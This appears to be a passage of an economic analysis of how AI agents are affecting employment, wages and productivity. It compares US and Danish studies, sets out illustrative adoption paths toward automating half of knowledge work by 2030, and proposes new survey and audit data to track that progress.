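AI developers' logs are a poor substitute for asking workers. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. Chat logs rarely show the user's occupation, so the software that classifies conversations tends to assign generic labels. It labeled more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. An analyst polishing a budget report and a lawyer polishing a contract would both get that label.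 Studies that use such logs to decide which occupations AI affects most may therefore be misclassifying workers.

### What the employment studies found

Researchers usually look for AI's effect on jobs by comparing people or firms that it should affect a lot with those it should affect less. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations by how much people use Claude for the tasks in each.

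Denmark has better data because researchers there can link surveys of AI use to official records of everyone's pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard did this for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, did it for firms that first reported using AI in 2023.

| Study | Comparison | Data end | Employment | Pay |
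|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers | Most of the change is in employment, not pay |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates, older graduates and young people without degrees | August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment | Not studied |
| Edlich and Slok | US occupations with more and less use of Claude | 2025 | No detectable effect | 6.7% decline in real wage growth |
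| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot adopters and similar nonadopters | December 2024 | No effect on hours above 2% | No effect above 2% |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 and nonadopters, each against its own trend | Late 2025 | 11% lower | No effect |

None of these studies found large job losses across a whole economy, which is strong evidence that the workforce claim was not true by mid-2026. Their findings differ on whether AI has begun to affect particular groups and whether any effect appears in jobs or in pay.

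The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. In October 2025 it reported that the mix had changed only slightly faster since the release of ChatGPT than it had when computers and the internet were spreading, and that some of the change had started before the release. This measure is useful for detecting a large upheaval, but it can easily miss early effects on beginners, because an occupation can stop hiring young people for a year or two with little change in its share of all jobs.

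### Young workers in America

The Stanford study's 19% measures how far employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen behind that of young workers in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. If each group had 100 workers when ChatGPT appeared and the less exposed group has since grown to 110, the exposed group would now have about 89, which is 19% fewer. Of the 21 missing jobs, 11 would be an actual decline and 10 would be growth that did not happen. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

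A large effect on workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations can be too small to see in national statistics. If this group would otherwise have made up 3% of all employment, a 19% gap would be less than 0.6% of all jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they see no widespread displacement.

They also found that the gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. An earlier version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, from November 2025, estimated a 16% relative decline, mainly in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but the division of occupations into these two groups is only as reliable as the usage data it is based on.

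Fairlie and Wu's results are hard to reconcile with a collapse in entry-level work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026 relative to earlier summers or to the two comparison groups. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, which adds nearly two percentage points to the rate. But graduates who cannot find work as programmers may take jobs in shops or schools, and would then count as employed. Both studies could be right, in which case AI has changed which jobs young people get more than whether they get one. Having to take a different job can still be a serious loss for an individual.

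Edlich and Slok's wage result deserves less weight. They rank occupations using Claude's logs, a method that Bick and colleagues think is likely to be inaccurate. The largest effect they find, a 24.3% decline in real wage growth, is among service workers, although personal service jobs have some of the lowest rates of AI use. Much of that decline may be due to something other than AI, such as the end of the rapid pay rises that followed the pandemic.

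### Why two Danish studies disagree

Humlum and Vestergaard measured people's earnings and hours before and after chatbots arrived, and compared the changes for those who adopted chatbots with the changes for similar people who did not. The estimated average effect on both earnings and hours was zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and reported large productivity gains.

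About 17% of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other parts of the job, which helps explain why hours did not fall. Adopters were slightly more likely to have changed occupation.

By contrast, Bonin and colleagues found that in the same country, employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 fell behind that of nonadopters, relative to each firm's earlier trend. The gap was about 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. They projected each firm's trend from its employment in 2021 and 2022. The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. In occupations with high AI exposure, adopters' employment was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

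The later end date explains only part of the difference, because the central bank's study already finds a gap after two years, about when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. The samples and definitions also differ. Humlum and Vestergaard looked at chatbots in 11 occupations, while the central bank's study covers any kind of AI, and its result comes entirely from smaller firms.

The result may also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose adopters had been growing by 8% a year and nonadopters by 4%, and both slowed to 2% for the next three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Adopters would end up 16% below their old trend and nonadopters 6% below theirs, a gap of ten percentage points even though AI had no effect. This is less likely to explain the entire result because the shortfall was larger in exposed occupations, but two years of data from right after a pandemic are a weak basis for a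 projection.

Causation may even run the other way. Lee points out that labor shortages can lead firms to invest in AI. A small firm that can't find an accountant may buy software instead, and it will then appear in the data as an AI adopter that hired fewer people. Bonin and colleagues don't claim a causal effect, because a firm may decide on its AI use and hiring plans together.

### Interest rates, overhiring and offshoring

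ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the steepest rise in American interest rates in decades and just after a hiring boom at technology companies. Remote work had also made it easier to move office jobs abroad. Higher interest rates, the end of the boom or offshoring could each have reduced hiring in the occupations that AI affects most.

The Stanford study partly controls for other influences on hiring, such as interest rates, by comparing workers within the same firm. If high rates make a bank cut hiring across the board, young people in jobs more and less exposed to AI should be affected equally, so the comparison cancels out the effect. This fails if the bank responds by canceling software projects, because that hurts young programmers more than young bank tellers. The gap was still widening in 2026, even though the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, which is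 mild evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

Overhiring should matter most at technology companies, and the 2025 version of the study found similar results without them. This makes overhiring a less likely explanation, although banks and retailers also hired a lot of programmers during the boom. The same version also tested for offshoring by excluding occupations that people can do remotely, and the result held.

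Fairlie and Wu complicate that conclusion with some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to the availability of remote work in each occupation. Employers may be offshoring these jobs, or managers may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Jobs that people can do from home are also largely the ones where agents can work, so it is hard to separate any effect of remote work from any effect of agents.

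The strongest evidence against blaming AI for the whole decline comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young people in exposed occupations, but the fall was no greater at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Bonin and colleagues did find lower hiring at adopters, but they attribute only about a quarter of the relative decline in exposed industries to adoption. The rest comes from those industries having more shrinking firms in general. Both studies therefore suggest that something other than AI accounts for most of the pattern in Denmark.

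That argument has a gap, because AI can reduce employment at firms that don't use it. A translation agency may lose its customers to a free chatbot and stop hiring translators without adopting AI. A comparison of adopters with nonadopters would count that agency as unaffected by AI.

According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, said that people who might have joined firms that adopted AI appeared to have found jobs elsewhere. If so, agents or chatbots could be taking over work without displacing many people, at least while other employers are hiring.

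### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Another approach is to count the job cuts that employers attribute to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks job-cut announcements, recorded more than 100,000 such cuts in the United States in the first half of 2026, according to CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs.

Companies have reasons to overstate how much of their employees' work AI has taken over. A company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Another may lay off staff to pay for data centers, in which case spending on AI caused the layoffs even though AI does none of the work those employees did. Some announced cuts never happen, as at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

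Companies also have reasons to understate AI's role in layoffs, since blaming AI can anger staff, unions and customers. More importantly, a count of layoff announcements leaves out jobs that employers never advertise. If the Danish central bank is right that smaller firms adjust by hiring less, such a count would miss almost all of the main effect so far.

Last winter, the Census Bureau asked businesses a more neutral question about how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% said it had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% saw no change. Yotzov and colleagues similarly found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. In principle, these surveys capture reduced hiring as well as layoffs. But they count firms rather than jobs, and a manager may not know how many people the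 company would have hired without AI.

In a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while 9% said it had helped them get a promotion or other advancement (SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026)). Applied to the whole workforce, 3% would be nearly 5 million people, about 50 times the cuts in the half-year layoff count. The poll covers a longer period, but that alone can't explain the difference. Fewer than 40 respondents reported losing a job to AI, and people rarely know for certain why they lost a job. Neither employers' nor workers' explanations for job losses are reliable enough to measure displacement.

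### Productivity and labor's share of income

If agents were replacing a lot of labor, the economy should eventually produce more for each hour people work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years. International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, in the same quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

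The productivity figure does not establish that AI is doing little, nor does the income figure establish that it is replacing workers.

The productivity figure happens to match the 2.1% of work hours that people say AI saves them, but it measures growth over a single year, while the reported saving is the total compared with having no generative AI. That reported saving has risen by only half a percentage point in two years, from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024. If people had turned all the extra time into output, it would have added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, or roughly an eighth of the total. Changes in demand, the mix of industries and how statisticians measure prices can easily hide an effect of that size.

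Spending on AI equipment makes both figures harder to interpret. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $412 billion in 2025, about 1.31% of American GDP, according to the trade publication TechInformed. In standard growth accounting, 1% more capital (such as equipment) per hour worked raises output per hour by about 0.4% if capital receives 40% of income. A boom in data centers can therefore raise measured productivity before offices change how they work. If the boom ends, productivity growth may slow while agents are becoming more useful.

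The same spending can lower labor's share of income without replacing anyone. Gross domestic income includes company profits and depreciation, the annual loss in value of buildings and machines. Suppose total income is $100 and employees receive $50. If chipmakers' profits and the depreciation of new servers add 80 cents, while jobs and pay stay the same, employees' share falls from 50% to 49.6%. Higher tariffs can have a similar effect, because gross domestic income also includes taxes on imports.

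A fall in labor's share would be better evidence of automation if it were concentrated in industries where agents do much of the work, and if hours there fell while output did not. The national figure combines those industries with construction, hospitals and farming.

### Why effects may appear late

New technologies often take years to affect productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call one version of this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips or stagnates and then rises. The dip comes from work that statisticians do not count as output. Suppose a finance department that normally produces 100 reports a year spends a tenth of its time this year connecting an agent to its accounts, writing down its procedures and training staff. It produces 90 reports for the same hours, so its measured productivity falls, even though the setup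 work is valuable. If it produces 120 reports next year, the statistics will show a rise of a third, which overstates the improvement.

Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the early part of this curve in Denmark, where employers have invested in training, new tools and oversight with no visible gain in earnings or hours. Around half of the firms in the central bank's study that had adopted AI said it had not yet been profitable. AI could also be used much more widely. Wan and colleagues found little recorded use of Claude for 79% of the tasks on which they estimated current models could save substantial time, although people may use other companies' models for some of these tasks.

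Weak productivity is as consistent with the J-curve as with a technology that doesn't raise productivity. Researchers can test the theory by following early adopters. If it is right, firms that reorganized around AI in 2023 or 2024 should start to outperform similar firms that waited, and the gap should appear before national figures change. A firm that is still paying for training and integration five years later, without any gains, would be evidence against the theory.

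Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by a modest 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Businesses have been good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. They were worse at predicting its effects. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries, so the executives' forecast of a 0.7% cut is weak evidence about jobs in 2029.

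## What automation on schedule for 2030 would look like in the data

No official statistic measures the automated share of hours, on which the hours claim depends. But researchers can measure some of its components and calculate how fast the total would have to grow for agents to replace half of all knowledge-work hours by the end of 2030. Data from 2027 and 2028 could then show whether automation is on schedule.

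### From what agents can do to the hours they replace

An agent replaces an hour of work only if it can do the task, somebody delegates the task to it, and somebody accepts the result. The time people spend on the agent then has to come off the total:

automated share = (share of hours in tasks agents can do × share of those hours delegated × share accepted) − share of hours spent instructing, checking and repairing.

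Suppose agents can do tasks that fill 70% of a finance department's hours. The department delegates half of that work and accepts 80% of the results, so the accepted work would have taken 28% of its hours. If instructing, checking and repairing take a quarter as long as the delegated work would have taken by hand, they use almost 9% of the hours, which leaves an automated share of about 19%.

Because the first three shares multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the total. With the same overhead, a department where agents can do 90% of the work, and which delegates 85% of that and accepts 90% of the results, would automate just under 50% of its work. Making the agents capable of every task would raise that share to 55%. Cutting the overhead from a quarter to a tenth would instead raise it to 61%, so quicker checking could help more than broader abilities. *Work Agents* (2026) similarly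 compares accepted work with total effort, including the effort of integrating results with other work, which a company could easily forget to count.

The first link has the most data, though the data are judgments about what agents could do. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two AI models to rate 18,796 tasks from the US government's database of occupations. According to these ratings, agents available in October 2026 could do substantial parts of the tasks that make up 78% of clerical work and 70% of professional work, but a person would usually still have to do an essential step or review the result. The tasks that agents could take over completely account for only 2.5% of working time worldwide. Tasks that take a person around 12 minutes were the most likely to be in this group.

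The partly or fully delegable share of world task time would have been 35% using only the stricter of the two models and 51% using only the more generous one. The occupation scores also had a correlation of 0.93 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had said in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean their index added little beyond exposure. The index does add ratings of the obstacles to delegation. By these ratings, 64% to 74% of the work in office occupations depends on systems, data or places that an agent normally can't reach.

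Nobody measures the second link in hours. Bick and colleagues ask workers which tasks they use AI for, and the answers include tasks the workers still do themselves. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, cites a Census Bureau survey in which 44% of firms that used AI were augmenting workers with it and 10% were using it to replace tasks, usually only a few. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) tracks delegation through agent configurations published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The configurations show what people set agents up to do, but not whether the agents did it.

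For the third and fourth links, experiments measure how often people accept an agent's work and how long they take to check it on selected tasks, and software projects record whether people adopted an agent's code. No regular survey collects this information for budgets, contracts or letters to customers.

Surveys can bypass the chain by asking workers how much time AI saves them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that a quarter of these workers said they had saved less than an hour, and 31% one to two hours. Such answers can't show which link is keeping the total low. A 2% share could mean that agents can do 70% of the work but companies delegate only 5% of that, or that agents can do 10% and companies delegate half of it. The share could rise quickly without better models only in the first case.

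### The pace required

Suppose agents replace 2% of knowledge-work hours at the end of 2026 and 50% at the end of 2030. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest cases remain. On the simplest such path, the logistic curve, the odds (the automated share divided by the rest) grow by the same factor every year. The odds are 1 to 49 at a 2% share and 1 to 1 at 50%, so they must grow 49-fold in four years, or about 2.65-fold each year.

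| Path (share at the end of each year) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 50% | 2% | 5.1% | 12.5% | 27.4% | 50% |
| From 1% to 50% | 1% | 3.1% | 9.1% | 24.1% | 50% |
| From 5% to 50% | 5% | 9.9% | 18.7% | 32.4% | 50% |
| From 2% to 20% | 2% | 3.7% | 6.7% | 11.8% | 20% |
| From 2%, at the recent US pace | 2% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.7% | 6.1% |

These paths are illustrations, not forecasts. The 2% starting value is roughly the share of work time that American workers say generative AI saves them across all work. The figure for agents in knowledge work could be lower, because most of that saving may come from chatbots, or higher, because office workers use AI more than most workers do.

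The last row extends the growth in the share of work hours from those survey answers. FRED lists that share as 1.41% for the last quarter of 2024 and 2.17% for the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach only about 6% by the end of 2030. The path to 50% therefore requires growth to accelerate sharply, which could happen if agents become much better than the ones most of these workers had used.

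At the end of 2027, the paths to 50% and 20% are only 1.4 percentage points apart, a gap that sampling error or faulty memory could hide. By the end of 2028 the gap is almost six points, and this is probably the first time that good data could distinguish the two paths. More than three-quarters of the rise to 50% would come in 2029 and 2030.

The survey might not show the acceleration at all, because its highest answer option is "more than 4" hours saved a week. On the path to 50%, the average knowledge worker would be saving five hours of a 40-hour week by the end of 2028.

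The curve also assumes that agents could eventually take over all of the work. If law, liability or customers' preferences permanently reserved 30% of hours for people, the share done by agents would have to rise earlier to reach 50% on schedule, passing about 15% at the end of 2028 and 32% at the end of 2029. The rise could also start later, which would fit forecasts in which AI improves suddenly once it automates AI research. But if the share were still 5% at the end of 2028, employers would have two years to hand over another 45% of their knowledge work, with little time to connect systems, reorganize jobs and learn which results to trust.

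### The effect on productivity

If agents save 20% of knowledge-work hours over four years, and knowledge work accounts for 40% of labor costs, the economy would need 8% less labor to produce the same output (0.2 × 0.4). Output per hour would rise by 8.7% (1/0.92), adding about two percentage points to annual productivity growth. American productivity has recently been growing by about 2% a year, so its growth rate would roughly double for those four years.

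The gain would probably grow each year. On the S-shaped path from 2% to 20%, it would be about 0.7 points in 2027, 1.2 in 2028, 2.1 in 2029 and 3.6 in 2030. The path to 50% implies gains of 1.3, 3.1, 6.7 and 11.3 points in the same years. Productivity data for 2027 will therefore be nearly useless for judging the schedule, but data for 2029 should be very informative.

This calculation assumes that employers either cut the saved hours or use them to produce something equally valuable. It also weights hours by pay, whereas the official measure counts every hour equally. If knowledge workers earn more than average, they account for less than 40% of hours, and cutting their hours would raise the official figure by less.

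Statisticians may also miss some of the output, such as the setup work behind the productivity J-curve. In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson point out that when a software company adds AI features to a product without raising its price, the statistics may not show the improvement. Such errors could hide much of the gain on the path to 20%, which would have added about 4% to output per hour by the end of 2029, but they could hardly hide the gain of about 11% on the path to 50%.

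### Hiring, prices and spending

Hiring should fall before employment does. If a fifth of a company's clerks leave every year and it replaces none of them, it will have about half as many after three years without any layoffs. The dashboard in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks payroll employment by age and exposure to AI, so it is a good place to look for early changes. On the path to 50%, the gap that researchers have found among young workers would have to spread to experienced ones by about 2029, because there are too few beginners to account for half of all hours.

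Hiring can fall for reasons other than AI. Goldschlag cites two studies that found the decline in jobs exposed to AI began before ChatGPT's release, and another that found work-from-home policies predicted declines in early-career hiring better than AI adoption did. The evidence for automation would be much stronger if hiring fell after particular firms adopted agents, and fell more steeply where those firms delegated more work to them.

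Freelance markets could react sooner, because clients can stop buying without laying anyone off. Goldschlag describes a study by Stevens, which found that businesses that relied more on online labor marketplaces cut their spending there as they spent more on AI. But average prices are a poor guide. Suppose clients buy 60 simple projects at $100 and 40 hard ones at $400, for an average of $220. If agents take over 50 of the simple projects, the average price rises to $340, even though freelancers have lost half their projects and 23% of their income. The price of an identical project, together with total spending, would be more informative. Even then, the price might fall because freelancers use AI themselves and competition makes them pass the savings on to clients.

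Spending on agents should rise with the hours they replace. If an agent costs a tenth as much as a person per hour replaced, the path to 50% implies that for every $100 employers would otherwise have paid knowledge workers, they will spend about $1.25 on agents at the end of 2028 and $5 at the end of 2030. But spending can also rise because agents run longer or fail more often, and it can stay flat while use grows if prices fall.

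For a single company, the most practical measure is staff hours per unit of output. As in a delegation trial, the count has to include everyone who works on the output, and the quality has to stay the same. If the finance department counted only its own analysts, moving the checking to contractors or another department would look like automation.

### Accepting work without review

For agents to replace half of all working hours, people will have to check much of the agents' work lightly or not at all. Programmers already do this to some extent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written changes proposed to popular software projects had no recorded review by a person, although some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

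Among projects with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Those projects were becoming more selective about skipping review, which they did much more often for tests than for bug fixes. Employers might show the same pattern if they first trust agents with everything and then learn where they fail, so a temporary fall in unreviewed work does not necessarily mean that delegation is failing.

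People can also check an agent's output while paying little attention to what it does along the way. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly less likely to approve actions this way.

People at AI companies examine only a tiny part of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calculates from Anthropic's reports that its staff review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity. That figure counts transcripts that people review after monitoring software flags them. It excludes the agent-written code that engineers read before using it, so it understates how much of the finished work people check.

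An increase in unreviewed work is a sign of automation only if errors do not increase too, because repairing them later also reduces the share of work counted as automated.

### Signs for each claim

The thresholds in this table are judgments, and the first two dates assume that companies begin suitable trials in 2027.

| Claim | Sign that would support it | Sign that would count against it | Earliest date | What could mimic support |
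|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | In most fields, graders who don't know the author accept agents' work on randomly chosen requests about as often as professionals' work, and checking costs less than doing the task | In late 2029, agents with full access still fail far more often than professionals at routine requests in several large fields | Late 2027 | Users delegate only easy work, or graders miss hidden faults |
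| Role | Many ordinary employers keep agents in shared roles for months at a time, and nobody directs the steps | Most employers end these roles or give each agent to a single user | 2028 | A person behind the agent sorts the requests and fixes its mistakes |
| Hours | In an occupation, human hours per unit of accepted output fall by more than half, including checking and repairs | At the end of 2028, the automated share is below 10% in every large occupation | 2028, in the occupations that suit agents best | Offshoring, lower quality, or work that moves to customers and other departments |
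| Workforce | Knowledge-work employment falls below half its expected level while output holds up | In late 2029, employment is within a few percent of its earlier trend | 2029 for a large fall, 2031 for official confirmation | Recession, offshoring, new job titles, or a decline that began before agents arrived |

Some official data will arrive too late to be much use. According to Goldschlag, the Census Bureau publishes its regular business survey within about a month, but the detailed annual count of jobs by occupation comes out the following spring, so the 2030 count would appear in spring 2031. A survey that will cover AI spending is slower still, with only the 2023 results available by mid-2026. At that rate, its 2028 figures would appear in 2031.

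The role claim has the weakest data because no regular survey covers it. Employers could answer simple questions about each agent, such as how many people send it requests, how long it has held its role and whether anyone approves each step. Without such questions, a company that gives every employee a private assistant would look the same in the statistics as one that has added an agent to its finance team.

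### Proposals for better data

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add AI questions to its American Time Use Survey, in which people describe how they spent a day. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that the questions are expected to run for two years from January 2027, though in July the bureau still needed approval from the White House budget office. This would be the first federal survey to link AI use to a detailed record of people's activities. Makridis and Brynjolfsson also want time-use surveys to distinguish tasks done with AI from tasks done without it.

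A diary with detailed enough categories could record the half hour an analyst spends instructing an agent and the hour and a half spent checking its draft. It would not show what the agent did while the analyst was in a meeting, or how long the analyst would have taken without the agent.

Another proposal comes closer to measuring delegation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) drafts questions for an annual supplement to the government's monthly household survey. Workers would report whether they had used AI that can attempt multi-step computer projects independently, how many tasks it had replaced, and whether their immediate team had grown or shrunk. But the highest answer for time saved is "4 or more hours" a week, which would be too low by the end of 2028 on the path to 50%. Removing that limit would help,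 as would asking how much work people had handed over entirely and how long they had spent instructing the AI and checking and fixing its work.

In Congress, the AI DATA Act would update the time-use survey and the monthly survey of job openings and turnover to help track AI's effects, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Kelly (2026). Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper have a bill to add AI questions to federal surveys (CQ Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

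Goldschlag would use the turnover survey to ask employers how many hires and departures were due to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation would give that survey a low priority because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month.

Both would rather get occupation data from the wage records that nearly all employers already send to state unemployment offices. Most states don't require employers to list each worker's occupation or hours, though Washington requires the occupation. Requiring occupation and hours nationwide would provide the best test of the workforce claim. It would also help test the hours claim if researchers could link the records to what each firm produces and how much it delegates.

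ITIF's *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* opposes new reporting requirements for businesses and recommends expanding existing worker surveys instead, because AI usually changes tasks before it changes the number of jobs. That is a good reason to start with surveys, but they are too small to track employment in detailed occupations.

AI companies could also publish their usage logs in a common format. Google has begun to release data, and the first version of its study covers 15 million interactions matched to occupations and tasks. Goldschlag proposes a standard method for all large AI companies, along with agreements that would let statistical agencies match AI customers to government records. The Foundation for American Innovation also suggests linking usage to data from payroll companies and job sites in *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*.

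Makridis and Brynjolfsson would convert each provider's records into a common unit based on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and publish the totals by industry and region. This index would be quick and cheap to produce, but it would measure how much agents run, not how much work they finish. An agent that fails five times may use more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try. To measure acceptance, the logs would also have to record whether the user kept, changed or discarded the result.

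Audits of finished work could fill that gap. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies track the share of agents' output that contains defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. They also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and listing the actions agents may take without approval. Companies could report sensitive results confidentially and let governments publish industry totals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also proposes testing whether staff understand the work AI has produced, which the measures reported by Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover.

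Other employers could use the same method. A company that accepts thousands of results a day could have experts recheck a random 1,000 of them every quarter. If 50 contained a serious error, the estimated error rate would be 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. The experts would have to redo enough of each task to find errors that a quick reading would miss, and the sample would have to include results that nobody had reviewed the first time.

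Because each of these sources has gaps, Lee proposes combining several indicators and checking them against one another. He also suggests forecasting competitions in which teams use the same data to predict adoption, wages and employment by occupation, and are scored repeatedly as the results come in. Forecasters who expect half of knowledge work to be automated by 2030 could then state in advance the figures they expect for the end of 2027 and 2028.
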